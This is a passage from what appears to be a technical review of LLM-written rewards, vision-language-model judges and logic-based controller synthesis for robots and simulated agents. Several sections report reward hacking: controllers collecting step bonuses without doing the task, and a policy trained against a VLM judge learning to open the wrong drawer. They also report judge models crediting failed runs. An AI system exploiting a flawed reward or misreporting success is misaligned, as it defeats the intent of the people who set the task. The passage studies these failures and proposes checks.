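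| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best driver's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The best generated reward beat one that experts had worked on for years, although seven of the ten full runs did not beat the expert reward. The first row is more informative about whether the rewards captured what the instruction meant. With human comments, even the version that tried one reward per round usually produced a driver that stayed within the limits. Without human comments, seven out of ten runs did not, even though they tried five rewards per round and used a VLM to choose between them. The comments from the person watching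 seem to be the main reason the drivers followed the second half of the instruction.

The LLM's reward functions covered what the instruction was about. All 200 that the researchers examined had terms for collisions, leaving the track and making progress, and they differed mostly in their weights. After the researchers refitted the weights, nearly all the rewards agreed almost perfectly with the best one. When they retrained drivers on the refitted rewards from two poor runs, one driver improved, while the other gained places but collided more. As in the heating example, where c was missing, the instruction names two goals, "win" and "good sportsmanship", without giving their relative weight.

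The VLM was a reasonable judge. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drivers without knowing which rewards had trained them, and two people agreed 78.5% of the time. The VLM agreed with people 74.1% of the time, but only 63.0% when it had the video without the game data. (Systems that score images instead of writing reward code depend on vision alone.)

The experiment covered one car on one track, and its measures are so narrow that a driver who blocks a rival without touching them stays within both limits. The researchers also asked for a driver that raced in reverse and one that drifted as much as possible. People who watched judged that one run was enough for each, but nobody measured how well the drivers performed.

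### Diagnosing bad rewards

Wang and colleagues took a closer look at why generated rewards fail. They used small grid worlds in which a robot has to find keys, open doors or cross lava, and four simulated robots with continuous movement. They found these faults when an LLM had one attempt and a basic prompt:

- Reward flooding, in which small payments at every step outweigh the task, as in the circles example.
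- Misunderstanding the environment, in which the code uses the wrong number for an action or reads a measurement that doesn't exist.
- Weak hints, in which the bonuses are too small to guide learning. This was rarer, and hard to tell from an ordinary failure to learn.

In the grid worlds, a controller trained on the new reward for 500 short runs, and software compared its average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%, the software warned that the controller might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If the reward was below 0.1 and success was below 10%, it warned that the hints might be too weak. The LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, received the warning along with the old code, the figures and a standing list of common mistakes. It used these to debug the code, with up to three revisions allowed before full training.

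The table gives average success rates over ten repetitions of the experiment.

| Task | No added reward | One LLM attempt | LLM with diagnostics | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

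On the first two tasks, the diagnostics appear to recover most of what a single attempt loses, but much of the gain came from the list of mistakes, which is general advice that could have been in the first prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave the LLM only the figures, without the list or the warnings, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the list but not the warnings raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

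So they put it there, together with a complete description of the environment. A single attempt by Haiku now reached 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2%. Every reward used in training now handled the environment's actions and measurements correctly. Revising these better rewards raised Opus 5 to 99.9% on both tasks but lowered Haiku to 46.5% on KeyCorridor. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already at 99.5% on DoorKey before revision and gained almost nothing. None of the six changes from revision, across three LLMs and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

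Generating more candidates also worked about as well as the diagnostic method, with the difference again within the noise. Haiku wrote two rewards, revised the better one twice and kept the best, using the same number of LLM calls and the same amount of training. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor.

False warnings of reward exploitation can make the reward function worse. Two of the simulated robots had to run or hop forward, a task with no defined success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside a reward of around 2,000. This triggered a warning every round, and the LLM responded by removing useful parts of the reward function. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule with one based on the trend in reward, which stopped the false warnings but didn't reliably improve performance.

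A gap between reward and success reveals exploitation only if the success check is sound. The check was sound in the grid worlds, because the robot had either reached the goal or not. Like Eureka, though, the method relies on a check that people wrote separately from the instruction, and it would not flag a robot that passed this check in a way its owner would hate.

### When hints slow learning

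Even a reward that favours the right behaviour can slow learning. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) studied language-based hints in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which Goyal and colleagues had reported large gains. They started with a baseline agent that received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, then added rewards for following written advice. These rewards came from either a trained neural network or a simulated scorer that was given the behaviour matching each sentence.

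| Agent | Learning speed (higher is better) | Training runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | 0.550 | 100% |
| With simulated scorer, exact matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| With simulated scorer, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| With simulated scorer, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| With trained scorer | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Partial credit caused the problem. When order didn't matter, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last sentence by walking to the door on the left, although it had no key. Huang and colleagues argue that a trained scorer can hardly avoid giving partial credit, because its scores are continuous and a near miss always earns something. They attribute earlier successes to weak baselines. Without the curiosity bonus, their own agent failed in every room, so language rewards could only help it. The easiest room was an exception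 in their results, as agents with language rewards learned faster there.

Their evidence concerns trained scorers. Code written by an LLM can test for an exact condition, such as holding the key, and reward it once, which is closer to the exact-match scorer that did no harm. Later results from Wang and colleagues are mixed. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did worse with LLM-written hints than with none, but hand-written hints also hurt, so language may not be the cause. On DoorKey-8×8, the result was the opposite of that on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A curiosity bonus alone left success below 1% at all three strengths tested, while LLM-written rewards with diagnostics reached 97.6%. Hints probably help when exploration alone rarely finds the goal, and interfere otherwise.

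### Skill and intention

A generated reward can produce a very capable controller even if no one has tested it against an instruction. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write an extra reward term and choose rules for adjusting the reward weights during training. This improved results, measured by total reward, by about 6.5% on average across six simulated robot tasks. That shows better training, but not whether the reward expressed what anyone wanted.

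Yu and colleagues came closer, because they wrote down an expected behaviour for each instruction. For "It's late in the afternoon, make the robot head towards the sunset", the robot had to face west, which tests interpretation because the instruction doesn't mention west. Most of their other checks were looser. For "Lift the {object} to 0.5 m", the object only had to stay above 0.4 metres for a second, however the arm moved on the way. They also point out that some desired behaviours, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words.

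Eureka provides the most direct evidence of a gap. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and they tried replacing it with a person's written comments when training a simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people videos of this runner and the one from the original search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, as the commenter had requested after watching earlier attempts.

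## Can a vision-language model judge whether behaviour matches the words?

If a vision-language model (VLM) scores the behaviour, a learning or search algorithm can work towards "form a cluster" without anyone defining a cluster in code. The VLM's score serves the same purpose as the hand-written fitness function in Eureka.

### Similarity scores

Early systems of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, relied on models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a sentence into another list of the same length. Its training pulls the two lists together when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

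reward = (v_image · v_text) / (|v_image| |v_text|)

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, names ZSRM, RoboCLIP and VLM-RM as early examples. Some systems used the similarity directly as a reward, and others treated the goal as reached once the similarity passed a threshold.

A picture can score well on similarity just for showing the right subject. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the arrangement, and "dots in a cluster" is (0.96, 0.28) while "scattered dots" is (0.96, −0.28). Their cosine similarity is 0.96² − 0.28² ≈ 0.84, so a picture that matched "scattered dots" perfectly would still score 0.84 out of 1 for "dots in a cluster". ZSRM also used descriptions of what the goal is not, which helps with this. In the example, subtracting the similarity to the opposite description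 gives the clustered picture a score of 0.16 and the scattered one −0.16.

Newer systems mostly ask a VLM a question about the picture and use its answer as the score.

### Instructions for simulated cells

The ZapGPT project, which evolves a neural network to push simulated cells around, has used two versions of a vision-language model (VLM) judge. *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson and colleagues, May 2025) used the first, a small VLM called Moondream2 that labelled each run with one word, "clustering" or "scattering". A network's score was the share of 30 runs in which the word matched the prompt.

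At first, Moondream2 received only a graph of the average distance between cells over time, so the researchers had already decided what clustering meant. Cells can move closer together and still end up in several small groups, so in later experiments Moondream2 also received a picture of their final positions. With a 5×5 grid of forces, the simplest search method shortened the distances but scored poorly on this picture. A genetic algorithm, which recombines a population of networks, did better.

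In the second version, from September 2025, Le and colleagues dropped the graph and the one-word answers. A run has four steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns the prompt into 384 numbers. The first version's encoder, BERT, had produced similar embeddings even for prompts with opposite meanings, so the researchers replaced it with one that separates them better.
2. The evolved network turns these numbers into a grid of arrows, each giving the direction and strength of a push.
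3. Fifty cells start at random positions in a square 500 pixels wide and move for 500 steps. The arrows push them, and cells that come too close repel each other.
4. A larger VLM, Mistral, receives the final picture and the prompt. It describes how the dots are distributed and rates the match from 0 to 1.

The researchers ran the evolutionary search 30 times for each of three grid sizes. The only prompt in training was "form a cluster".

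### Ratings and distances

Mistral never received the distances between cells, so they are an independent check on its ratings. For each grid size, Le and colleagues took the searches with the best and worst final ratings and ran each resulting network 30 more times. The average distance between cells fell significantly with the best network at all three grid sizes. With the worst networks it changed little or inconsistently, and at 5×5 it hardly changed. This is good evidence that a rating can guide a search towards real clustering without a hand-written measure of it.

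They then gave the best network eight new prompts, with 30 runs each.

| Prompt | Average rating | Standard deviation | Average distance between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | 0.073 | fell |
| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | 0.222 | fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | 0.000 | fell |
| Clustering | 0.920 | 0.047 | fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | 0.035 | rose |
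| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | 0.063 | no significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | 0.267 | rose |
| Scattering | 0.767 | 0.218 | rose |

"Drift apart from one another" received the third-highest rating, although it was the only prompt that failed the distance test. "Scatter apart" and "Scattering" passed the test but received much lower ratings. This is probably because Mistral was given only the final frame. The cells start at random positions, which already look scattered, so a network that barely moved them would still produce an image that fits "drift apart" quite well. Mistral would also need the first frame to detect the lack of movement.

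The distance test also has a flaw, because the average distance between cells can be high even when the cells are clustered. Le and colleagues report that cells given scattering prompts often gathered in several clusters at the corners and edges. Cells placed at random in the square are about 261 pixels apart on average, but cells split evenly into tight bunches at the four corners are roughly 430 pixels apart. Whether that counts as scattering depends on what the person wanted.

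All eight ratings were significantly above 0.5, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that the behaviour matched the prompts. But 0.5 is only the midpoint of the scale, and they did not measure how Mistral rates pictures unrelated to the prompt. If such pictures scored 0.65, a rating of 0.673 would be very weak evidence of a match. Mistral was also the judge during training, so any quirk in its ratings that the search had learned to exploit could raise the test ratings too.

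### Did the words do the work?

Three inexpensive controls would help to settle whether the network responded to the meaning of the prompts.

- Run the same prompts through untrained networks with random weights. A field that simply pushes every cell to the right would pile them against one wall and cut the average distance from 261 pixels to about 167, whatever the prompt.
- Rate every final picture against all eight prompts. Pictures from clustering prompts should score high on the four clustering prompts and low on the four scattering ones.
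- Give the trained network an unrelated sentence, such as "make a sandwich". If the cells scatter, then scattering may be what this network does with any unfamiliar input.

Le and colleagues report none of these. They did compare ratings from the first and last generations, but only for the prompt used in training.

The results do show that the prompt affected the cells, because the same network brought them together for four prompts and spread them out for three, which a fixed field could not do. But this is weaker evidence than seven independent successes, because the clustering prompts resemble the training prompt and the scattering prompts resemble each other. A network whose arrows happened to point outwards for sentences about scattering would pass most of the test. Repeating the test with networks from the other searches would show whether the result was luck.

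### How often judges pass failed runs

Robotics researchers have tested VLM judges on a much larger scale. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue for using them. They trained robot policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and the more accurate models produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83). A learned progress score from 1 to 5 worked almost as well as the simulator's true reward, while a learned pass-or-fail score did significantly worse. They also trained their own judge, RoboReward-8B. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, it led to more successes than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and came closer to matching human-provided rewards.

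Accuracy on unfamiliar recordings is lower than this might suggest. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether the robot had succeeded in each of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole.

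RoboReward-8B averaged 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general-purpose model it was built from. On the clips from Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, both scored 0.71. The other four judges built specifically to detect robot failures also scored below their base models, two of them only slightly. Specialised training seems to have fitted these models too closely to particular datasets. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of about 81%, but on a test where almost 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample, it labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

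One of the 14 sources consists of 30 scripted failures, so the share a model judges successful is its false-positive rate. Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of them in the main test and 43% in a second run with different settings. GPT-4o passed 47%, and RoboReward-8B passed all 30. Navasardyan and colleagues found that another model, Gemma-4-31B, tended in its written reasoning to assume success and look for proof of failure. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. More reasoning probably wouldn't have helped, since Gemma reasoned at greater length when it was wrong than when it was right.

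Some simple changes reduce the errors. *VLAW* (2026) describes a judge that passed too many failed runs when it answered yes or no. Accepting a run only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first crop the video to the region that decides the outcome. This raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

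Liang and colleagues used newer models, testing 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. They focused on failures that resemble success, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. They counted a failed run as falsely credited if its final score reached the median for completed runs of the same task.

| Judge | False credit, failures resembling success (34 runs) | False credit, runs that completed nothing (33 runs) |
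|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder (built for robots) | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general-purpose) | 6% | 15% |
| Robometer (built for robots) | 9% | 21% |
| TOPReward (built for robots) | 56% | 58% |

The best figures are encouraging, but a judge has to meet a high standard. One that used the median score of completed runs as its pass mark would reject about half of them, including many good runs. A lower pass mark would let through more bad runs.

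VLM judges are much better at ranking whole runs than at following a run from moment to moment. The second ability matters if the score is to guide learning at every step. In 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. But in 54 cases where the correct score fell because the robot had put something in the wrong place, general-purpose VLMs that scored the whole video lowered their score at most 6% of the time. They detected dropped objects more often, probably because a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress.

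A common way to test such scores is to check that they rise over the course of successful videos. Liang and colleagues point out that a score based only on elapsed time would pass this test perfectly.

No judge in the study had a way to report that the camera angle hid the outcome. In 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, most general-purpose VLMs usually reported progress when comparing one frame with the next. The prompt forced them to choose between progress and regress, which partly explains this result. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed almost flat.

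People also care about how a robot does a task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human scores for real robot runs. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of runs as people did 72–77% of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of their own recordings, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

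Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures in the training data. When they showed one of the models videos of failed runs along with step-by-step scores, its agreement with people improved by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Another possible explanation is that video lacks force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these runs well without such signals. That seems right for a spilled cup or a knocked bowl but is less convincing for a peg that stops just short of its hole. Human scores on the same clips would settle the question, but FailBench has none.

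### Training against a judge

A judge that makes occasional mistakes on recorded runs can do more damage during training, because the policy changes in response to the judge's scores. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the robot sometimes pulled that one instead. The researchers trained copies of the same policy on different rewards, then tested them in simulation and on a real robot arm.

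| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's own check | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, the policy trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than it did what the instruction asked. Someone who tracked only the success rate would still conclude that the training had worked.

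Testing Robometer beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. On the starting policy's runs, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. Against wrong-drawer runs alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A stricter threshold would help little here. In a related experiment, Robometer's standard threshold, a success probability above 0.6, accepted 89% of wrong-drawer runs and only 73% of successes.

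Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that maximises reward but penalises departures from the starting policy:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Here π₀(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ under the starting policy, π(τ) is its probability after training, r(τ) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. With light training, any kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs.

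In simulation, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61. The average for all runs was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every run receives the average reward for its kind and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of successes by e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, of wrong-drawer runs by e^1.22 ≈ 3.4, and of other failures by e^0.36 ≈ 1.4. After rescaling the shares to total 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%. Both gain share from the low-scoring failures, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer runs.

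The value 0.5 is illustrative, and real training follows the formula only roughly. With stronger training, the outcome depends on which runs score highest. In one set of experiments, wrong-drawer runs scored highest, and the success rate fell.

The formula suggests a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels the starting policy's runs, and the judge scores them. If wrong-object runs score above the average of the runs they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. Three of the studies used Robometer's scores to train a robot to stack a red cube on a wooden block, each with a different arrangement of the red cube and the decoy cubes. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement the check flagged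 and eliminated them in the other two.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then renders new pictures for the judge. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the new pictures show that drawer in its original position. With this change, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 16.0% of simulated runs and 10.8% of runs on the real robot, close to the results with the simulator's own check. The fix depends on the instruction naming what should move. "Clear the table" doesn't name the objects on the table, so the software would put every cup and plate back before rendering the new pictures.

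## Does translating an instruction into logic guarantee the right controller?

A VLM judge can misjudge any single run, whereas a trajectory either satisfies a temporal logic formula or does not. For some systems, an algorithm can construct a controller along with a proof that every run will satisfy the formula. This eliminates learning error, which remained possible for all the trained controllers in the earlier experiments. But the proof does not show that the formula matches the original instruction.

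### Linear temporal logic

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is built from propositions that are true or false at each time step, such as "the vehicle is in the blue region", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | X green: be in green at the next step |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F yellow: reach yellow |
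| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬purple: never enter purple |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | blue U brown: stay in blue until reaching brown |

The operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F blue means the vehicle keeps coming back to blue forever, while F G blue means it eventually enters blue and never leaves. LTL can express the order of events but not durations in seconds. A related language, signal temporal logic (STL), adds time limits and measured quantities, so it can express "arrive within 20 seconds" or "stay at least a metre apart".

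### Building a controller from a formula

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) applied a standard four-step construction method to a model of a two-wheeled vehicle that drives among coloured regions.

1. Software divides the vehicle's possible states into a finite number of cells and its possible commands into a finite list. For each cell and command, it works out every cell in which the vehicle could end up. There are usually several, because the vehicle may be anywhere in the first cell when it receives the command. This finite model is called the abstraction.
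2. A second program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records progress. For "visit blue and then yellow", it needs three states: blue not yet visited, blue visited but yellow still to come, and done.
3. The software pairs every cell with every state of the automaton, so that each pair records both where the vehicle is and what it still has to do.
4. An algorithm treats the result as a two-player game. The controller picks a command, and an imaginary opponent picks which of the possible cells the vehicle lands in. The controller wins if it completes the task whatever the opponent does.

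The algorithm solves this game backwards. It starts with all the pairs in which the task is done, then adds any pair from which some command leads only to pairs already in the set. Suppose that "forward" from cell A can end in cell B or cell C, and only B is in the set so far. "Forward" is no use, because the opponent would choose C. If "left" always ends in B, the algorithm adds A and stores the command "left". It repeats this until it finds nothing more to add. The final set is the winning set, and the stored commands are the controller. (Tasks that go on forever, such as G F blue, need a nested version of the same computation.)

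If the vehicle starts in the winning set, every run satisfies the formula. The proof depends on the abstraction listing every cell the real vehicle could reach, so the guarantee would not hold if the vehicle skidded in a way the model does not include.

Bayat and colleagues' method produced a controller for 97.27% of the requirements that Claude Opus 4.7 had translated correctly and the software could handle, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. But Claude Opus 4.7 had translated only 48.37% of the requirements correctly. For the rest, the same method would prove that a controller satisfies a formula that doesn't match the requirement.

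### Two readings of "go to yellow after blue"

The instruction "go to yellow after blue" could be a request for a trip or a rule about what to do after entering blue:

- trip: F(blue ∧ F yellow)
- rule: G(blue → F yellow)

The trip formula requires the vehicle to visit blue and then yellow, while the rule requires only that whenever the vehicle is in blue, it later reaches yellow.

| Route | Satisfies the trip formula | Satisfies the rule |
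|---|---|---|
| Never enters blue | no | yes |
| Visits blue, then yellow, and stays there | yes | yes |
| Visits blue, then yellow, then returns to blue for good | yes | no |

If the person wanted the vehicle to travel to the blue area, but the software translated the instruction into a rule that didn't require the trip, the vehicle could stay parked outside the area forever and still be proven to satisfy the rule.

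Requiring both formulas is safer. Let L(φ) be the set of trajectories that satisfy a formula φ, known as its language. Any trajectory that satisfies both formulas satisfies each one separately, so

L(trip ∧ rule) ⊆ L(trip) and L(trip ∧ rule) ⊆ L(rule)

A controller that satisfies both is therefore correct whichever one the person meant. But if the person meant only the rule, the vehicle will make an unrequested trip to blue. The rule permits this trip, so it will pass a check against the formula, though the person may still mind.

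Combining the two formulas is also not enough if the person meant "don't go to yellow until you have been to blue", which is ¬yellow U blue. A vehicle that goes to yellow, then blue, then yellow again satisfies both the trip formula and the rule but violates this third formula.

### How often translations are right

Translation errors are common even when the output is a valid formula. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on 70 requirements. Without any aids, the best model wrote grammatically valid formulas 95.7% of the time, but only 68.5% of its answers had the expected meaning. The researchers also point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time, and that no authority exists to decide which formula is correct.

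*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that LLMs did well on sentences with a clear condition and response, and worse on those about permission or exclusion. For one requirement, the models often wrote the implication backwards. A hypothetical requirement that "the gate may open only if the train has stopped" should be written as G(open → stopped). The reversed formula, G(stopped → open), requires the gate to open whenever the train stops and allows it to open while the train is moving.

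An early tool, described by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, shows the user how it translated each fragment of the sentence so that they can correct the fragments. Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The tool's first attempt matched the expert's meaning in 44.4% of cases, and up to three rounds of corrections raised this to 86.11%. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant that b should hold now or at the next step, while the tool required b exactly two steps later. (Many readers would probably understand it as b at both of the next two steps.)

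Scores on translation benchmarks depend heavily on which parts of the task the benchmark leaves out. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 43 sentence patterns. When the sentences used placeholders, such as "prop_1 or prop_2 holds", the best system translated 100% of them correctly. When it also had to work out that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" referred to an object called wine_glass, the share of correct formulas fell to between 46% and 60%, depending on the setting.

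Some formulas are still hard to translate when the English uses placeholders. Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas with much more varied structures and gave each four English versions with placeholders. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68.98% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 66.75%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger, had more nested temporal operators or needed bigger automata. Sentence length made little difference once the researchers had accounted for these properties.

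### Combining ten translations

Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, a method from November 2026, accept that translations will sometimes be wrong and try to limit how often a wrong one produces a controller. The system works as follows:

1. An LLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro, translates the sentence ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Software discards invalid formulas and those that no trajectory can satisfy. It groups the others into equivalence classes, so that formulas with the same meaning are together, and ranks the classes by size.
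3. It takes one formula from each of the k largest classes and joins them with "and". The result is Φₖ = ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₖ. If there are fewer than k classes, it uses all of them.
4. The synthesis algorithm tries to build a controller for Φ₁, then Φ₂, and so on up to Φₖ. If every attempt succeeds, the system issues the controller for Φₖ. If any attempt fails, it abstains, which means that it issues nothing.

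Suppose six of the ten translations of "go to yellow after blue" are the trip formula, three are the rule, and one is G ¬yellow, which is a mistake. With k = 1, the system builds a controller for the trip formula. With k = 2, the controller must satisfy both the trip formula and the rule. With k = 3, it would also have to stay out of yellow. No controller can satisfy all three formulas, so the system abstains.

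Let φ* be the intended formula. The system does not need to find φ* itself. It is enough that every trajectory allowed by Φₖ is also allowed by φ*, a condition known as language inclusion:

controller's trajectories ⊆ L(Φₖ) ⊆ L(φ*)

The loss for a sentence is 1 if the system issues a controller and L(Φₖ) is not included in L(φ*). Otherwise it is 0, including when the system abstains. If φ* is the rule in the example, the loss is 1 at k = 1 and 0 at k = 2 and k = 3.

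The loss can never rise as k grows, because each added formula can only remove trajectories from L(Φₖ). Without the strict condition in step 4, the loss could go from 0 back to 1 if a computation ran out of time at k = 2 but succeeded at k = 3.

### Choosing k with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting such as k so that the expected loss stays below a chosen limit, α. It needs a calibration set, which here consists of n specifications whose intended formulas are known. Bayat and Jungers choose the smallest k for which

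(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no k meets the condition, the system abstains on every request.

The calibration set had 300 specifications. With α = 0.15, the total loss may be at most 0.15 × 301 − 1 = 44.15. The total can be fractional because several sentences can share one intended formula, and the loss for that formula is the average of the losses for those sentences.

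The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next request, whose actual loss is not yet known. If all 301 losses were known, we could choose the smallest k for which they added up to at most 0.15 × 301 = 45.15. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the 301 cases, its expected loss at that k would be at most 0.15. Using 1 in place of the unknown loss gives the same k or a larger one, and a larger k never increases the loss, so the limit still holds.

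Bayat and Jungers then tested the system on 826 other specifications. The last column of the table is the first divided by the second.

| Method | Issued and wrong | Issued | Wrong among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 22.68% | 88.54% | 25.6% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.15 | 13.49% | 84.55% | 16.0% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.20 | 16.40% | 86.33% | 19.0% |
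| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.25 | 22.89% | 89.54% | 25.6% |

At α = 0.15, the system combined up to three classes. It cut the rate of wrong controllers by about two fifths and issued only slightly fewer controllers overall.

The guarantee limits wrong controllers as a share of all requests, so the share of issued controllers that are wrong can be higher than the limit. A system that issued controllers for only 20% of requests could get three quarters of them wrong and still meet a limit of 15%. Here, about 16% of the issued controllers were wrong. Some of these may still have behaved as intended, because "wrong" means only that Φₖ did not guarantee the intended behaviour.

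Bayat and Jungers also report an error rate of 34.52% for a single translation when the formula had to be exactly equivalent to the intended one. This figure is not comparable with 13.49%, which uses a looser definition of a correct answer that accounts for more than half of the difference.

### When all the translations agree

Combining translations of a sentence helps only if at least one of them contains what the others missed. As the number of combined translations rose from one to ten, the share of sentences whose combined formula was satisfiable and implied the intended one rose from 72.61% to 82.22%. For most of the remaining 18%, all ten translations together still left out part of the task. Ten translations often give only one or two different answers. In a trial with 40 sentences, the ten translations of each sentence fell into an average of 2.28 classes.

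In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate sentences into STL five times. Of the consistent answers, 37.5% were still wrong. Their system therefore adds a second test, in which one LLM turns the formula back into English and another compares this with the original sentence. Conformal risk control sets the score a translation needs to be accepted.

Together, the two tests separated right from wrong STL translations better than either did alone, but they could not make up for a poor translator. On LTL, GPT-5.2 was wrong about 50–65% of the time, and the system rejected every translation at a risk limit of 10%. NL2RCtrl also rejected everything at that limit, because no value of k brought its total calibration loss down to the required 29.1 or less. Rejecting everything keeps the risk within the limit but leaves the person without a controller.

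### Who wrote the intended formulas?

The statistical guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new request would not change their joint probability distribution. This assumption would fail if, for example, engineers calibrated the system on warehouse instructions and then used it in a hospital.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested translation on tasks both like and unlike those used for calibration. Its system uses two LLMs to build a formula one symbol at a time, and asks a person to choose when the models leave more than one option open. With a target of 99% correct translations, it achieved 99.24% on robot delivery tasks like those used for calibration, but only 84.5% on communication, human-interaction and exploration tasks. With a target of 95%, it achieved 79.5% on the second group.

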